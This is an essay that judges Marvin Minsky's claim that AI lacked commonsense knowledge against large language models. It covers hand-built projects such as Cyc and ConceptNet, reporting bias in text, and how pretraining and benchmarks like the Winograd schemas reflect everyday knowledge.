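# Marvin Minsky's claim that AI lacked commonsense knowledge, judged against large language models

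## What Minsky said machines were missing

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory with John McCarthy in 1959 and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 1969. From the 1980s on, he argued that AI was stuck because machines lacked common sense. Common sense, as he used the term, consisted of commonsense knowledge and commonsense reasoning. The knowledge is the everyday facts and expectations about objects, people and events that nearly everyone has and rarely states. Commonsense reasoning means finding the relevant parts of that knowledge and applying them to the situation at hand.

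Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have since acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, an approach Minsky had considered and doubted. So anyone can now test each part of his claim against working machines.

### String and chips

Minsky often used string as an example of commonsense knowledge. *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (2000), his essay for a computing magazine, points out that any child who hears the word "string" knows dozens of things about it. A string can pull an object but not push it. It is bad to eat, and it can't be made into a balloon. A box must be open before string can be put in it. People get annoyed if someone takes their string. Each fact is trivial, but together they cover mechanics, diet, containers, property and emotions, and the child has them all available at once.

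His other stock example was the sentence "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips." It came from Douglas Lenat, who in 1984 had begun Cyc, a project to enter commonsense knowledge by hand in a formal logical language. A reader takes "he" to be Fred, puts the two men in a restaurant a few feet apart, and assumes that Fred is a customer and the waiter is on duty. The reader also assumes that the chips are potato chips, not wood chips or cow chips, and that Fred has no particular ones in mind, expects them within minutes, and will start eating soon after they come. Some of the inferences listed in Minsky's essay are very specific: the portion is one to five ounces, the waiter is probably over 15, and the date is later than 1853, when potato chips first appeared. Fred also assumes that the waiter has worked all this out.

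Hardly any of that is in the sentence. People can leave so much out because they count on the listener to fill it in, and a computer in 2000 lacked the knowledge to do that.

### Why a child was harder than an expert

The argument behind these examples goes back to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky's book of very short essays. On one page, which Smaill, in *Fundamentals of AI*, set students at Edinburgh to analyze, Minsky asks why machines managed adult tasks before childish ones. One program could handle difficult logic problems by 1956, and another could do college-level calculus by 1961, but no robot had the vision and coordination to stack children's blocks until the 1970s.

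Minsky argued that much expert thinking is simpler than play. Neither the logic program nor the calculus program contained more than a hundred or so facts, and most of those were similar. A child who builds a house of blocks has to deal with shape, color, time, support and balance, and also has to keep track of what she is doing. This variety takes a lot of work to master because each kind of knowledge needs its own representation, the form in which a machine holds it (such as logical rules, a network of linked concepts, stories or numerical weights), and skills suited to that form. A lawyer does this work once and can then add new cases easily. Someone who set out to learn a few diseases, a few kinds of lawsuit, some blueprints and some orchestral scores would have to do it again for each subject. Minsky compared this to learning many languages, each with its own grammar and idioms, and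 children do something similar all day.

Programmers' habits made the problem worse. In the 2000 essay, Minsky described their standard method as finding the best way to represent a problem, then the best way to represent the knowledge it requires, then the best procedure. Each step is sensible, but the resulting program can do only one job. The robots of the day were similarly limited. They could assemble intricate machinery in factories but couldn't help with housework because, as Minsky argued in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), homes lack the constraints that factories place on what can happen.

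This account is convincing for hand-written programs. But it assumes that different kinds of knowledge need different forms, and that either a programmer or evolution has to supply them. A system that could hold all its knowledge in one form, and find that form by itself, would avoid the difficulty. Minsky knew of proposals for such systems and did not expect them to achieve much.

By 2003 Minsky was angrier, and he told an audience at Boston University that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s." Baard (2003) reported the speech for Wired News in *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research*. People still quote the line, usually without his complaint about expert systems, the 1980s programs that imitated specialists in fields like law and medicine. He said their builders had to start over for every new kind of problem because the programs never accumulated any common sense. His date was loose, since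 his *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* (2008), a handout for a talk at MIT, describes rapid progress lasting until around 1980.

Minsky made the claim most fully in the chapter on common sense in *The Emotion Machine* (2006). A July 2005 draft of the chapter, *Part VI. Common Sense* (2005), is online, and the wording of the printed book may differ. In the draft, Minsky granted that programs could beat people at chess and diagnose heart attacks, but pointed out that no machine could yet read a book, clean a house or baby-sit. He blamed programmers for giving each program only the knowledge they thought its problem would need, while every normal child picks up millions of fragments of knowledge. He was still teaching the chapter to MIT students in *Lecture 9* (2011).

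### Four claims in one

Over those twenty-five years the wording changed more than the substance. Evidence can bear on one part of the claim and leave the others alone, so it helps to take them separately:

1. Machines lacked broad everyday knowledge and would stay brittle without it.
2. The amount they needed was large but finite.
3. They could not simply read it off the web, and a network that started from scratch would not learn it.
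4. The knowledge would be useless without ways to retrieve and apply it.

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) used the word "brittle" for programs that are hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually give no indication that they have reached their limits. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis and scored on a par with experts in bacterial disease. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but it could not represent illness or death, so no rule could connect a prescription to its purpose.

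Minsky was optimistic about how much knowledge a machine would need. He guessed in the 2005 draft that it might need only a few dozen million items, which would take a lot of typing but could be finished.

Minsky was more pessimistic about shortcuts to commonsense knowledge. He said that web pages leave out what everyone finds too obvious to write down. He also doubted "baby machines," programs meant to begin with simple learning and build on it. By his account, several projects had tried this, and each made progress at first and then stopped, probably because the programs never developed good new ways to represent knowledge. He allowed that very large neural networks could learn useful things but expected them "to never develop much cleverness," because they store everything they learn as numbers. He still wanted to use all of the methods together. His objection was to doing without the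 intricate learning machinery that he thought a human baby begins with.

Minsky wrote in the draft that none of our knowledge would be any use unless we also had effective ways to apply it to problems, and he counted those ways as a large body of skills in their own right. Every time he wrote about common sense at length, he said that AI needed more than a bigger list of facts. Popular versions leave out this claim about use. In Baard's news story, for instance, common sense amounts to notions such as "water is wet," and the remedy is Cyc with its million-odd rules, so a reader could easily think a bigger list would be enough.

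A person knows millions of things and would be overwhelmed if they all came to mind together, yet she can usually recall the few she needs in a moment. Such retrieval is hard to achieve with an ordinary database, which files items by what they are like, because someone with a problem often knows only what she wants to get done, not what kind of item she is looking for. In 1990 Minsky gave the example of two armchairs of identical shape, which are equivalent for anyone who wants to sit down but quite different for anyone who has to lift them or pay for them. He therefore suspected that children learn to link each new piece of knowledge to the goals it might serve, the situations in which it is likely to fail, and its side effects. A mind also needs to notice when its current method isn't working and switch to another, a job he gave to what he called reflective levels.

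His colleagues at the MIT Media Lab made the same distinction. *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* (2002), an essay about their effort to collect everyday facts from volunteers, treats commonsense knowledge and commonsense reasoning as separate problems, and concedes that millions of facts are necessary but not sufficient. Twenty years later, Brachman and Levesque (2022) still complained in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that researchers had focused on large numbers of small bits of knowledge. They argued that no quantity of these adds up to a system that shows common sense the way a person does.

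Asking a machine whether a string can push a box tests whether it has the fact. Testing Minsky's claim about using knowledge requires a harder question, one that doesn't mention the fact but that the machine must use the fact to answer correctly.

### What kind of bottleneck?

Minsky is often said to have thought that common sense was *the* bottleneck in AI. That summary combines at least three ideas, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

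Minsky's claim can mean simply that machines lacked an important ability, which he certainly believed. He wrote in the 2008 handout that no program at the time could distinguish a dog from a cat or answer questions that four-year-olds can.

It can also mean that gaining this ability would let machines gain the others. Lenat made this case most clearly. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) used the word "bottleneck" for both brittleness and the labor of getting knowledge into a machine, and they proposed one solution to both. They argued that the more a system already contains, the easier it is to add something new, because the new item usually resembles an old one. Lenat (1995) later described the hand-entered facts as a "critical mass" that would let the machine collect further knowledge through language understanding and machine learning. Minsky argued a version of this in the 2000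 essay, where he said that a system will struggle to improve itself until it has enough commonsense judgment to tell which changes would be improvements.

It can also mean that researchers had to work on common sense directly, because it would not emerge from work on other problems. This is a claim about research strategy, and it explains most of the heated argument in 2003. Minsky credited only Lenat with committing himself to the work. In Sabbatini's *Interview with Marvin Minsky* he said he knew of no more than five people working on commonsense problems. The reasoning, given in the Media Lab essay, was that people would not be able to build a machine that learned common sense automatically until they had some experience of building it into a system by hand.

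Minsky's critics in 2003 mostly disputed his strategy. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon who was then president of the field's main American association, told Baard that his colleagues were building systems to detect very subtle patterns in huge amounts of data. Mitchell said the open question was which research strategy would lead from there to an integrated, autonomous agent. One can accept that machines in 2003 had no common sense and badly needed it, and still think Mitchell's colleagues had the better plan.

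McCarthy shared Minsky's diagnosis. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he proposed a program called the advice taker, which people could improve just by telling it things. He counted a program as having common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew. *Programs with Common Sense* credits Minsky as a partner in the design but notes that he was not responsible for the paper's views. By 1984 McCarthy was calling the understanding of commonsense facts and methods "the key problem facing artificial intelligence," a claim about as strong as any Minsky made. But they disagreed about the remedy. McCarthy wanted to express common sense in formal logic, and Lenat built Cyc on a logical language, whereas Minsky thought no single representation would be enough.

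### How a large language model is trained

A large language model is a neural network, essentially an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a computer feeds the network passages from web pages, books and program code. For each passage, the network produces a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The computer then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The computer adjusts all the weights very slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this process across trillions of pieces of text.

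Nobody has to enter a rule about string during pretraining. But a network will predict the end of "she tied up the package with" more accurately if its weights somehow reflect what people do with packages, and the same goes for waiters and chips.

A pretrained network only continues text, so developers train it further to make it useful. They show it examples of good answers, adjust it toward responses that people or other models rate highly, and give it problems in subjects like mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. All of this changes the same weights that pretraining set. Whatever the finished model has learned about string is stored in those weights, a form of representation from which Minsky expected little.

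## Collecting common sense by hand: Open Mind Common Sense and ConceptNet

Minsky thought people could type common sense into a machine because he thought there wasn't very much of it.

### How much is there to know?

In the 2005 draft, Minsky arrived at his few dozen million items by rough counting. A person knows thousands of words, each linked to as many as a thousand other items, and hundreds of uses and properties of thousands of common objects. She may also know thousands of things about tens of people, hundreds about hundreds of people, and tens about as many as a thousand. From this, Minsky estimated perhaps a million items in each important "realm" of life, such as the physical or the social. He multiplied by a few dozen because it is easy to think of a dozen realms but hard to think of a hundred. The count is generous, since his figures for people multiply out to tens or hundreds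 of thousands of items rather than a million.

Minsky checked the total against experiments on memory. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer concluded that none of his subjects could learn any kind of material faster than about two bits per second for an extended period. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) At that rate, even 63 years of learning without sleep would yield at most about 4,000 million bits, which would fit on a compact disc. That is about 130 bits for each of 30 million items. Minsky cites about six bits per word for typical text, so each item could be a sentence of twenty-odd words, and the two estimates are at least compatible. He conceded that nobody had a good way to measure sensory and motor skills, which might need far more bits.

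Minsky's own estimate had grown a great deal since his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), where he guessed that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. He doubted that anyone could find ten areas in which they had more than ten thousand "links" each, a hundred things they knew a thousand things about, or a thousand things with a hundred links each, all of which multiply out to 100,000. He thought a million elements, if well organized, should be enough for a very great intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI, quoted the passage in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), including Minsky's advice to unconvinced readers to "multiply the figures by ten."

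Minsky noted that he adapted the 2005 argument from the 1968 one, yet its estimate is about 300 times larger. Lenat's 2002 estimate was higher still, at 100 million items for an adult. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, most likely because nobody had settled what counts as one item.

### Asking the public

Push Singh, a graduate student at MIT who worked with Minsky, helped start Open Mind Common Sense to collect such items from volunteers over the web. The site opened in September 2000. In *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, Singh (2002) justified the project by arguing that every ordinary person already has the knowledge machines lack, and that the web had put millions of them within reach.

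Visitors could choose from about 25 activities. One displayed a short story, "Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor," and asked visitors to type in the background knowledge it brought to mind: Bob wanted to feel better, people with colds sneeze, the doctor wore a stethoscope. Other activities asked visitors to describe a photograph or fill in a blank, such as "A hammer is for ____." A program can parse a filled-in blank more easily than a free sentence, but Singh kept both because he worried that blanks alone would gather only a tiny part of what people could express. When he sorted the first 400,000 or so entries into about 90 sentence patterns, a third of the entries didn't fit any pattern.

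Singh had considered using Cyc's logical language but did not expect the public to learn it. He also thought a program might reason directly over English sentences, and he built a search tool to test this. He observed that someone new to search engines is likely to type "my cat is sick" when she needs a vet. The tool combines that sentence with a few stored English statements, including that people care about their pets, that a cat is a kind of pet, and that a veterinarian helps sick animals. One rule replaces "cat" with "pet," giving "my pet is sick." Another turns caring about a pet into wanting it to be healthy. Since a veterinarian makes sick pets healthy, the program concludes "I want to call a veterinarian" and searches for that.

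The example depends on eight rules that someone wrote to suit it. The rule that replaces "cat" with "pet" would also turn "a cat has whiskers" into "a pet has whiskers." In Singh's printed chain, "sick animals" becomes "sick pets," a step that none of the eight rules allows.

### A hundred and thirty years of typing

Singh and his colleagues evaluated the collection in 2002, when 9,296 people had contributed 456,195 items. The results were good for unpaid contributors with no training. Seven judges rated a sample of about 3,000 items, classed 12.3% as garbage, and gave a mean rating for truth of 4.28 out of 5. *ConceptNet 3* (Havasi, Speer and Alonso, 2007) reports that the judges also considered 84% of the items common enough for someone to know by high school.

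Speed was a bigger problem than quality. The site had gathered those items over about two years, at roughly 228,000 a year. At that rate, 30 million would take about 130 years, and Lenat's 100 million about 440.

More volunteers could have shortened the wait. The average contributor had entered 49 items, so some 610,000 people entering as many each could have supplied 30 million, and a crowd that large was possible on the web. But people repeat each other, so the more a collection holds, the less each newcomer is likely to add. By 2007, 101 users had independently entered the fact that dogs are a kind of animal. The pace also dropped. *Beating Common Sense into Interactive Applications* (Lieberman, Liu and colleagues, 2004) gives a total of about 690,000 items in November 2004, which works out at only about 100,000 new items a year since the evaluation.

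### From sentences to a network

Most programs cannot do much with a collection of English sentences, so the group converted theirs into ConceptNet, a network of concepts joined by labelled links. According to Havasi and colleagues, the program that built the 2007 version corrected common misspellings, broke up complex sentences, and compared each result with an ordered list of patterns. "A trunk is part of a car" matches a pattern for parts, so it becomes a PartOf link from "trunk" to "car."

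The program then removed minor words, cut the remaining ones to their stems, and put the stems in alphabetical order. "An endangered species of plant" became "endang plant speci," and any phrase that reduced to the same stems counted as the same concept. Each link began with a score of 1. The score rose when other people entered the same statement and could fall when users voted against it, which helped weed out entries like "A garage is for asdfghjkl."

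Volunteers left gaps because nobody thinks to mention every feature of every object. In *AnalogySpace*, Speer, Havasi and Lieberman (2008) filled some of these gaps by treating ConceptNet as a large table, or matrix, with a row for each concept and a column for each feature. Each entry is positive if people have asserted that the concept has the feature, negative if they have denied it, and zero if nobody has said either way.

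Suppose people have entered that cats and dogs are both pets with fur and a tail, but have mentioned four legs only for dogs. A method called singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix *A* as a product, *A* = *UΣV*ᵀ. This amounts to a sum of simple patterns, each of which gives one weight to every concept and one to every feature. Truncating the sum means keeping only the *k* strongest patterns. Here is the calculation for this small example with *k* = 1:

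| | is a pet | has fur | has a tail | has four legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, as entered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, as entered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, approximated | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Dog, approximated | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 |

A single pattern cannot reproduce the difference between the two animals exactly, so it makes them more alike. The cat's zero for having four legs becomes 0.49, which amounts to a guess that cats have four legs too. Speer and colleagues kept 50 patterns when they analyzed the real network. The strongest one separated things people want, such as love and vacations, from things they don't, such as slavery and losing their keys.

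To test the guesses, they asked 40 students and recent graduates to rate a mixture of statements. On a scale where random combinations scored 0 and statements entered by people scored 100, the new guesses averaged 87.5. Guesses from an older method, which handled each type of link separately, averaged 78.1. The website then showed such guesses to volunteers as questions. But the new method worked by applying known features to similar concepts, so it could not produce a feature that nobody had entered for any concept.

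### What became of the collection

Students and researchers at the Media Lab built many small programs on this data. In a tourist phrasebook, the user could enter an unusual situation, such as having just been arrested, and get translations of related sentences about lawyers and bail. A phone keyboard completed "train st" as "train station." An email editor displayed a face that reacted to the emotion in a message as the user typed.

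Lieberman and colleagues chose applications in which mistakes did little harm, since a user can ignore a bad suggestion. They acknowledged that these were early prototypes and that coverage was spotty, and they trusted the inferences only when the chains were short and nothing critical depended on them. None of the programs did general-purpose commonsense reasoning.

Havasi, who co-founded the project, reports in her short account *Open Mind Common Sense* that the English collection eventually passed one million sentences from more than 35,000 contributors. That is about a thirtieth of 30 million. Sister projects gathered sentences in Portuguese, Korean, Japanese and Dutch. The Japanese collection ran until 2016, and the volunteer effort has since ended.

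ConceptNet kept growing. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million links, 18.1 million of which came from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary. These include entries such as the Czech word for "cold," so the total can mislead by looking close to Minsky's target. Other links came from online games, the lexical database WordNet, facts extracted from Wikipedia, and a public portion of Cyc. Researchers later turned ConceptNet's links into test questions for language models.

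### Cyc's larger attempt

Lenat paid specialists to do the work that Singh asked volunteers to do, and Cyc's logical language was precise enough for a program to prove conclusions from their entries. In one demonstration, a user asked for a picture of someone disappointed, and Cyc found one of the runner-up in the Boston Marathon. It inferred that the runner-up was disappointed because a marathon is a contest, the goal of a contest is to come first, and people who miss their goals are disappointed.

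Cyc had over a million facts and rules by 2002 and about 24.5 million by 2017, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. That was close to Minsky's figure of a few dozen million, but only a quarter of Lenat's. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, the labor alone would have cost more than $100 million. Cyc was useful in particular applications, but it never gained a child's broad competence or became able to learn the rest for itself.

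### Too few facts, or the wrong form?

Defenders of these projects had two explanations. One was that the systems still had too little knowledge, and Lieberman and colleagues called coverage sparse compared with what people bring to a situation. This is plainly true of Open Mind Common Sense but harder to accept for Cyc, unless Lenat's estimate of 100 million was more accurate than Minsky's.

The other explanation was that nobody had built adequate machinery for using the knowledge. Minsky predicted in 2002 that Cyc's items might need links to goals and pitfalls, like those he thought children build. Singh later worked on programs with reflective levels. This explanation fits the sick cat example better, since the facts there were fine but the rules were weak.

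*SemEval 2012 Task 7* (2012) says that work on hand-written logical theories progressed slowly, partly because laboratories had no common measure for comparing their systems. The paper presents a shared test of commonsense reasoning about causes.

Dreyfus thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *What Computers Can't Do* he argued that even a chair is more than a set of facts. To recognize one, a person draws on the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and the inevitability of fatigue, none of which can be isolated from the rest of human life. Adding rules to say which facts matter doesn't help, because the machine then needs more rules for applying those rules, without end. On this view, the problem of searching a huge store of facts may exist only because programmers divided knowledge into separate facts.

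Some of the volunteers' sentences support him. "At a wedding, the bride and groom exchange rings" sounds like common sense, but at a Hindu wedding they exchange necklaces. The sentence depends on a setting its author didn't think to mention. Two students at the Media Lab built a tool that prompted people to add such context, but each addition is another sentence with its own unstated assumptions.

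Still, Dreyfus's conclusion was too sweeping. He applied it to every digital computer program because all of them receive their data in discrete pieces. AnalogySpace ran on a digital computer, and it could predict that cats have four legs without storing that fact as a separate entry. The failure of long lists of sentences and rules is evidence against that form of knowledge, but a computer might still succeed with another form.

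By 2016 ConceptNet's developers were combining it with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, one list per word, that a program learns from the words that appear nearby in ordinary text. Speer and colleagues took two existing sets of embeddings and adjusted them so that words linked in ConceptNet had more similar numbers. The combination answered 56.1% of a set of SAT-style analogy questions correctly, better than other systems built on embeddings and slightly below the average human test-taker. One set of embeddings came from 100 billion words of news and the other from 840 billion words of web pages, text that no volunteer had written to teach a machine common sense.

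## How language models got everyday knowledge from text

### The silent piggy bank

In the 2000 essay, Minsky imagined an entrepreneur asking why nobody builds a system that searches the entire web for the knowledge it needs. Minsky answered that people had never recorded much of this knowledge because it had "always seemed so obvious."

In the 2005 draft, Minsky illustrated the point with a story typical of young children's reading books. The example goes back to Eugene Charniak's research at MIT in the early 1970s. Mary gets an invitation to Jack's party and wonders if he would like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. A reader assumes that it is Jack's birthday, that Mary needs a present for him, that kites cost money, and that coins would have rattled. None of this is in the story. Minsky argued that because everyone knows such things, we "scarcely ever write them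 down," so a machine could search the whole web without finding what it needs to understand a book for small children.

Minsky had another argument, which would apply even if all the facts were online. In 2000 he wrote, "You cannot learn X until you possess some suitable way to represent X." By this argument, a program that can't represent a gift can't learn from Mary's story that kites make good gifts, so somebody would have to design the representations before the program could start reading.

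### What people leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme described how text misstates how common things are, because people write down what is notable and leave out what is obvious. They called this reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times. People write "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time." They mention plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although a motorcycle is roughly 650 times as likely to crash per mile traveled. Gordon and Van Durme warned that this bias might limit how much human knowledge a machine could learn from text.

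But these counts support a weaker claim than Minsky's. They show that text misrepresents how often things happen, yet it still contained 725,034 mentions of breathing. Gordon and Van Durme thought that people never state some basic knowledge, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, because they learn it before they can talk. But they also listed ways that unstated facts leave traces. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break.

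Vanderwende (2005), a researcher at Microsoft, tried to exploit such traces in the same year that Minsky circulated his draft. *Volunteers Created the Web* proposed treating people who wrote web pages as unwitting contributors to Open Mind Common Sense. Her program searched for sentence patterns that reveal background assumptions. For example, "a bat is the only mammal that can truly fly" implies that most mammals don't fly. The phrase "but luckily" was another useful signal, since saying that a burn luckily didn't leave a scar suggests that burns often do.

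Her evaluation was small, with one judge and 300 statements that the program had drawn from dictionary definitions, not from the web. The judge threw out 26% as nonstandard or garbage, compared with 19.6% of a sample of the Open Mind volunteers' entries. The rest scored higher for truth than the volunteers' entries but lower for generality, and some were useless, such as "Some people stay away," which came from the definition of "absentee."

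Ten years later, programs of this kind had collected far more facts but had not come much closer to common sense. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, described NELL, a program that had been collecting facts from the web since 2010. It had gathered 89 million candidate facts, about two million of them with high confidence, but those it had learned most recently were facts like Louis Armstrong playing the trumpet. Davis and Marcus pointed out that a robot waiter should know not to serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, and questioned how often any text mentions that.

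### Why predicting words recovers unwritten facts

Vanderwende's program needed a sentence from which it could extract a fact. A language model can learn a fact in pretraining without such a sentence, as long as the fact affects what people write next.

Probably very few people have written that a piggy bank with coins in it rattles when shaken. But anyone who knows this will finish the sentence "The piggy bank made no sound, so it was ___" with "empty" much more often than with "full" or "blue." Suppose one network gives "empty" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.05. If the next word is "empty," the penalty is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for the first network and −ln 0.05 = 3.0 for the second, so training pushes the second network's weights much harder toward "empty."

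A network could lower its penalty on that one sentence by memorizing it. But the same weights also have to predict sentences about a jar that clinked, a purse that felt light and a child who had spent all her savings. The training text is far too long to memorize in full, so weights that capture something the sentences have in common, such as the fact that loose coins make a noise, reduce the total penalty much more efficiently. They also help the network predict sentences that weren't in its training text.

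The average penalty shows what the network ends up with. Suppose writers finish the sentence with "empty" 60% of the time and with something else the other 40%. Treating all the other words as one option, a network that gives "empty" the probability *p* has an average loss of

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*).

This comes to 1.82 when *p* is 0.05, 0.67 when *p* is 0.6, and 1.85 when *p* is 0.99. It is lowest when *p* is exactly 0.6. Training thus moves the network's probabilities toward how often people write each word after the preceding words.

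A language model learns how often people write about things, which can differ a great deal from how often those things happen. Because of this reporting bias, a network that used only overall word counts would rate murder as more common than breathing. But a language model's predictions depend on the preceding words. Although people rarely mention normal breathing, they do mention it when someone can't breathe, so after "he had been underwater so long that he could hardly," the likely next word is "breathe."

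How well a program chooses the right word depends a lot on how much of the preceding text it can take into account. In June 2015 Davis and Marcus gave Google Translate the sentences "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working." It correctly chose the German word for "laboring" in the first and the word for "functioning" in the second, because it had statistics on which words occur close together. When they put a few more words between the subject and the verb, it used "functioning" for the electrician and "laboring" for the telephone. Nearly all large language models now use a design called the transformer, introduced in 2017, which can draw on every earlier word in a long passage.

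Pretraining also gets around much of Minsky's argument about representations. The network starts with a list of random numbers for each word, and training adjusts those numbers along with all the other weights. Nobody has to design a representation of gifts, because the network develops one as it learns which words tend to appear near "birthday" and "kite". People still had to design the network itself, and early tests suggest that its design mattered a great deal.

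### Testing what the models had learned

Researchers later used the volunteers' collection to test models that had learned from ordinary text. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took 11,458 facts from ConceptNet that had one-word answers. They found a volunteer's sentence for each fact, hid the answer, and had several models rank about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank. The larger version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, did best, ranking the expected word first 19.2% of the time. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of link was right 4.8% of the time.

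The scoring behind the 19 percent figure was harsh. For "Birds have ___" the expected word was "feathers," but BERT ranked "wings" first. For "A pond is for ___" the expected word was "fish," and BERT's top answer was "swimming." *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticizes the test because many words can correctly fill one blank. Other answers were worse than the volunteers', such as BERT's top answer of "cry" for what a joke would make you want to do.

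The smaller BERT scored 15.6%. ELMo, an older kind of network of similar size, scored 6.2% even though it was trained on more text (5.5 billion words against 3.3 billion). ELMo read the text before the blank and the text after it separately, while BERT combined the two. This comparison bears on Minsky's point about design, because more text was evidently not enough without a network that could make good use of it.

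In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to imitate ATOMIC, a collection of everyday causes and effects written by paid crowd workers. They gave GPT-3 a few human-written examples at a time and let it continue the pattern. It produced 165,000 events and then completed statements about them. For example, it wrote that someone who starts running gets in shape, and that a person will sing a song unless she can't remember the lyrics.

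The result was 6.5 million statements, compared with about 600,000 of the same types in the human collection. Human raters accepted 78.5% of the machine's statements and 86.8% of the crowd workers'. Some of the machine's failures were absurd, such as the statement that a man can't find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. West and colleagues then had people judge 10,000 of the statements and used those judgments to train a second model to filter out bad ones. The strictest filter left 2.5 million statements, and raters accepted 96.4% of them.

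West and colleagues estimated that the human collection cost about $40,000 and the machine's $6,000. At those rates, 30 million items would cost about $2 million from crowd workers and less than $30,000 from GPT-3. Minsky's plan was affordable, at least if paid workers could have avoided repeating each other, but GPT-3 had made it unnecessary to ask them.

These statements covered only seven types of link, all concerned with what people do, want and feel. They were better training material than the human-written statements for one task but not for another. West and colleagues trained a smaller model to complete statements of the same kind. Raters accepted 87.5% of its answers when it had learned from the strictly filtered machine collection, and 81.5% when it had learned from the human one. However, *CAR* (2023) describes an experiment in which models trained only on the machine-written collection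 did no better on five sets of commonsense questions than models trained on the much smaller human one. The paper's explanation is that quality and diversity matter more than quantity.

### The fall of the Winograd schemas

Researchers had meanwhile built tests that were supposed to require common sense. The best known was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small." "It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a simple trick such as always picking the nearer noun will be right only half the time.

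*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces later progress on the challenge. At a 2016 competition no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a system built on a pretrained language model got 72.5% of a standard set of 273 sentences right, and by November another had reached 90.1%. The successful systems had extra training on similar problems, but they started from pretrained models, and nobody had programmed them with facts about trophies.

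Although they had helped create the test, Davis and Leora Morgenstern joined Kocijan in concluding that success on it does not demonstrate commonsense reasoning. Several researchers had given the same warning before any program came close to succeeding, so the conclusion was not just a reaction to the programs' success. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that clever engineers would find ways to solve this one narrow type of problem without solving the problem of understanding. It was also hard to check that the sentences met the test's rules. For example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast breaks the rules, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together anyway.

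Later tests have had similar problems. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most plausible of four endings to a description of an everyday activity. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3% in 2023, about the same as people. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found that many of the questions contained errors or had more than one good answer. When they replaced the descriptions with meaningless filler text, models still chose the same ending as before more than 65% of the time. A model can evidently do quite well by picking the ending that sounds most natural by itself.

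High scores on these tests are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, but there is other evidence that models have the knowledge. Davis and Marcus opened their 2015 article with questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Current chatbots answer both correctly and can explain why Mary's piggy bank made no sound.

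### Room for a lifetime of memories

Minsky put the upper limit on what a person learns in a lifetime at 4 billion bits, a figure that can be used to estimate how large a network would need to be to store as much. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or weight. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random data and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter.

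Storing Minsky's lifetime total of 4 billion bits would take 2 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 1 billion at 4 bits. Phones can now run models with 2 billion parameters. BERT's larger version had 340 million, enough for between a sixth and a third of the total, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, enough for at least 87 lifetimes.

This compares only capacity, and language models use much of theirs on things no child knows, such as programming languages and the birthdays of minor politicians. Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Everyday facts that rarely influence what people write would presumably take more parameters to store. But even at 1 bit per parameter, a network with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, would be large enough. Storage was therefore not the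 obstacle, if Minsky was roughly right about how much people know.

### Did people supply the knowledge after all?

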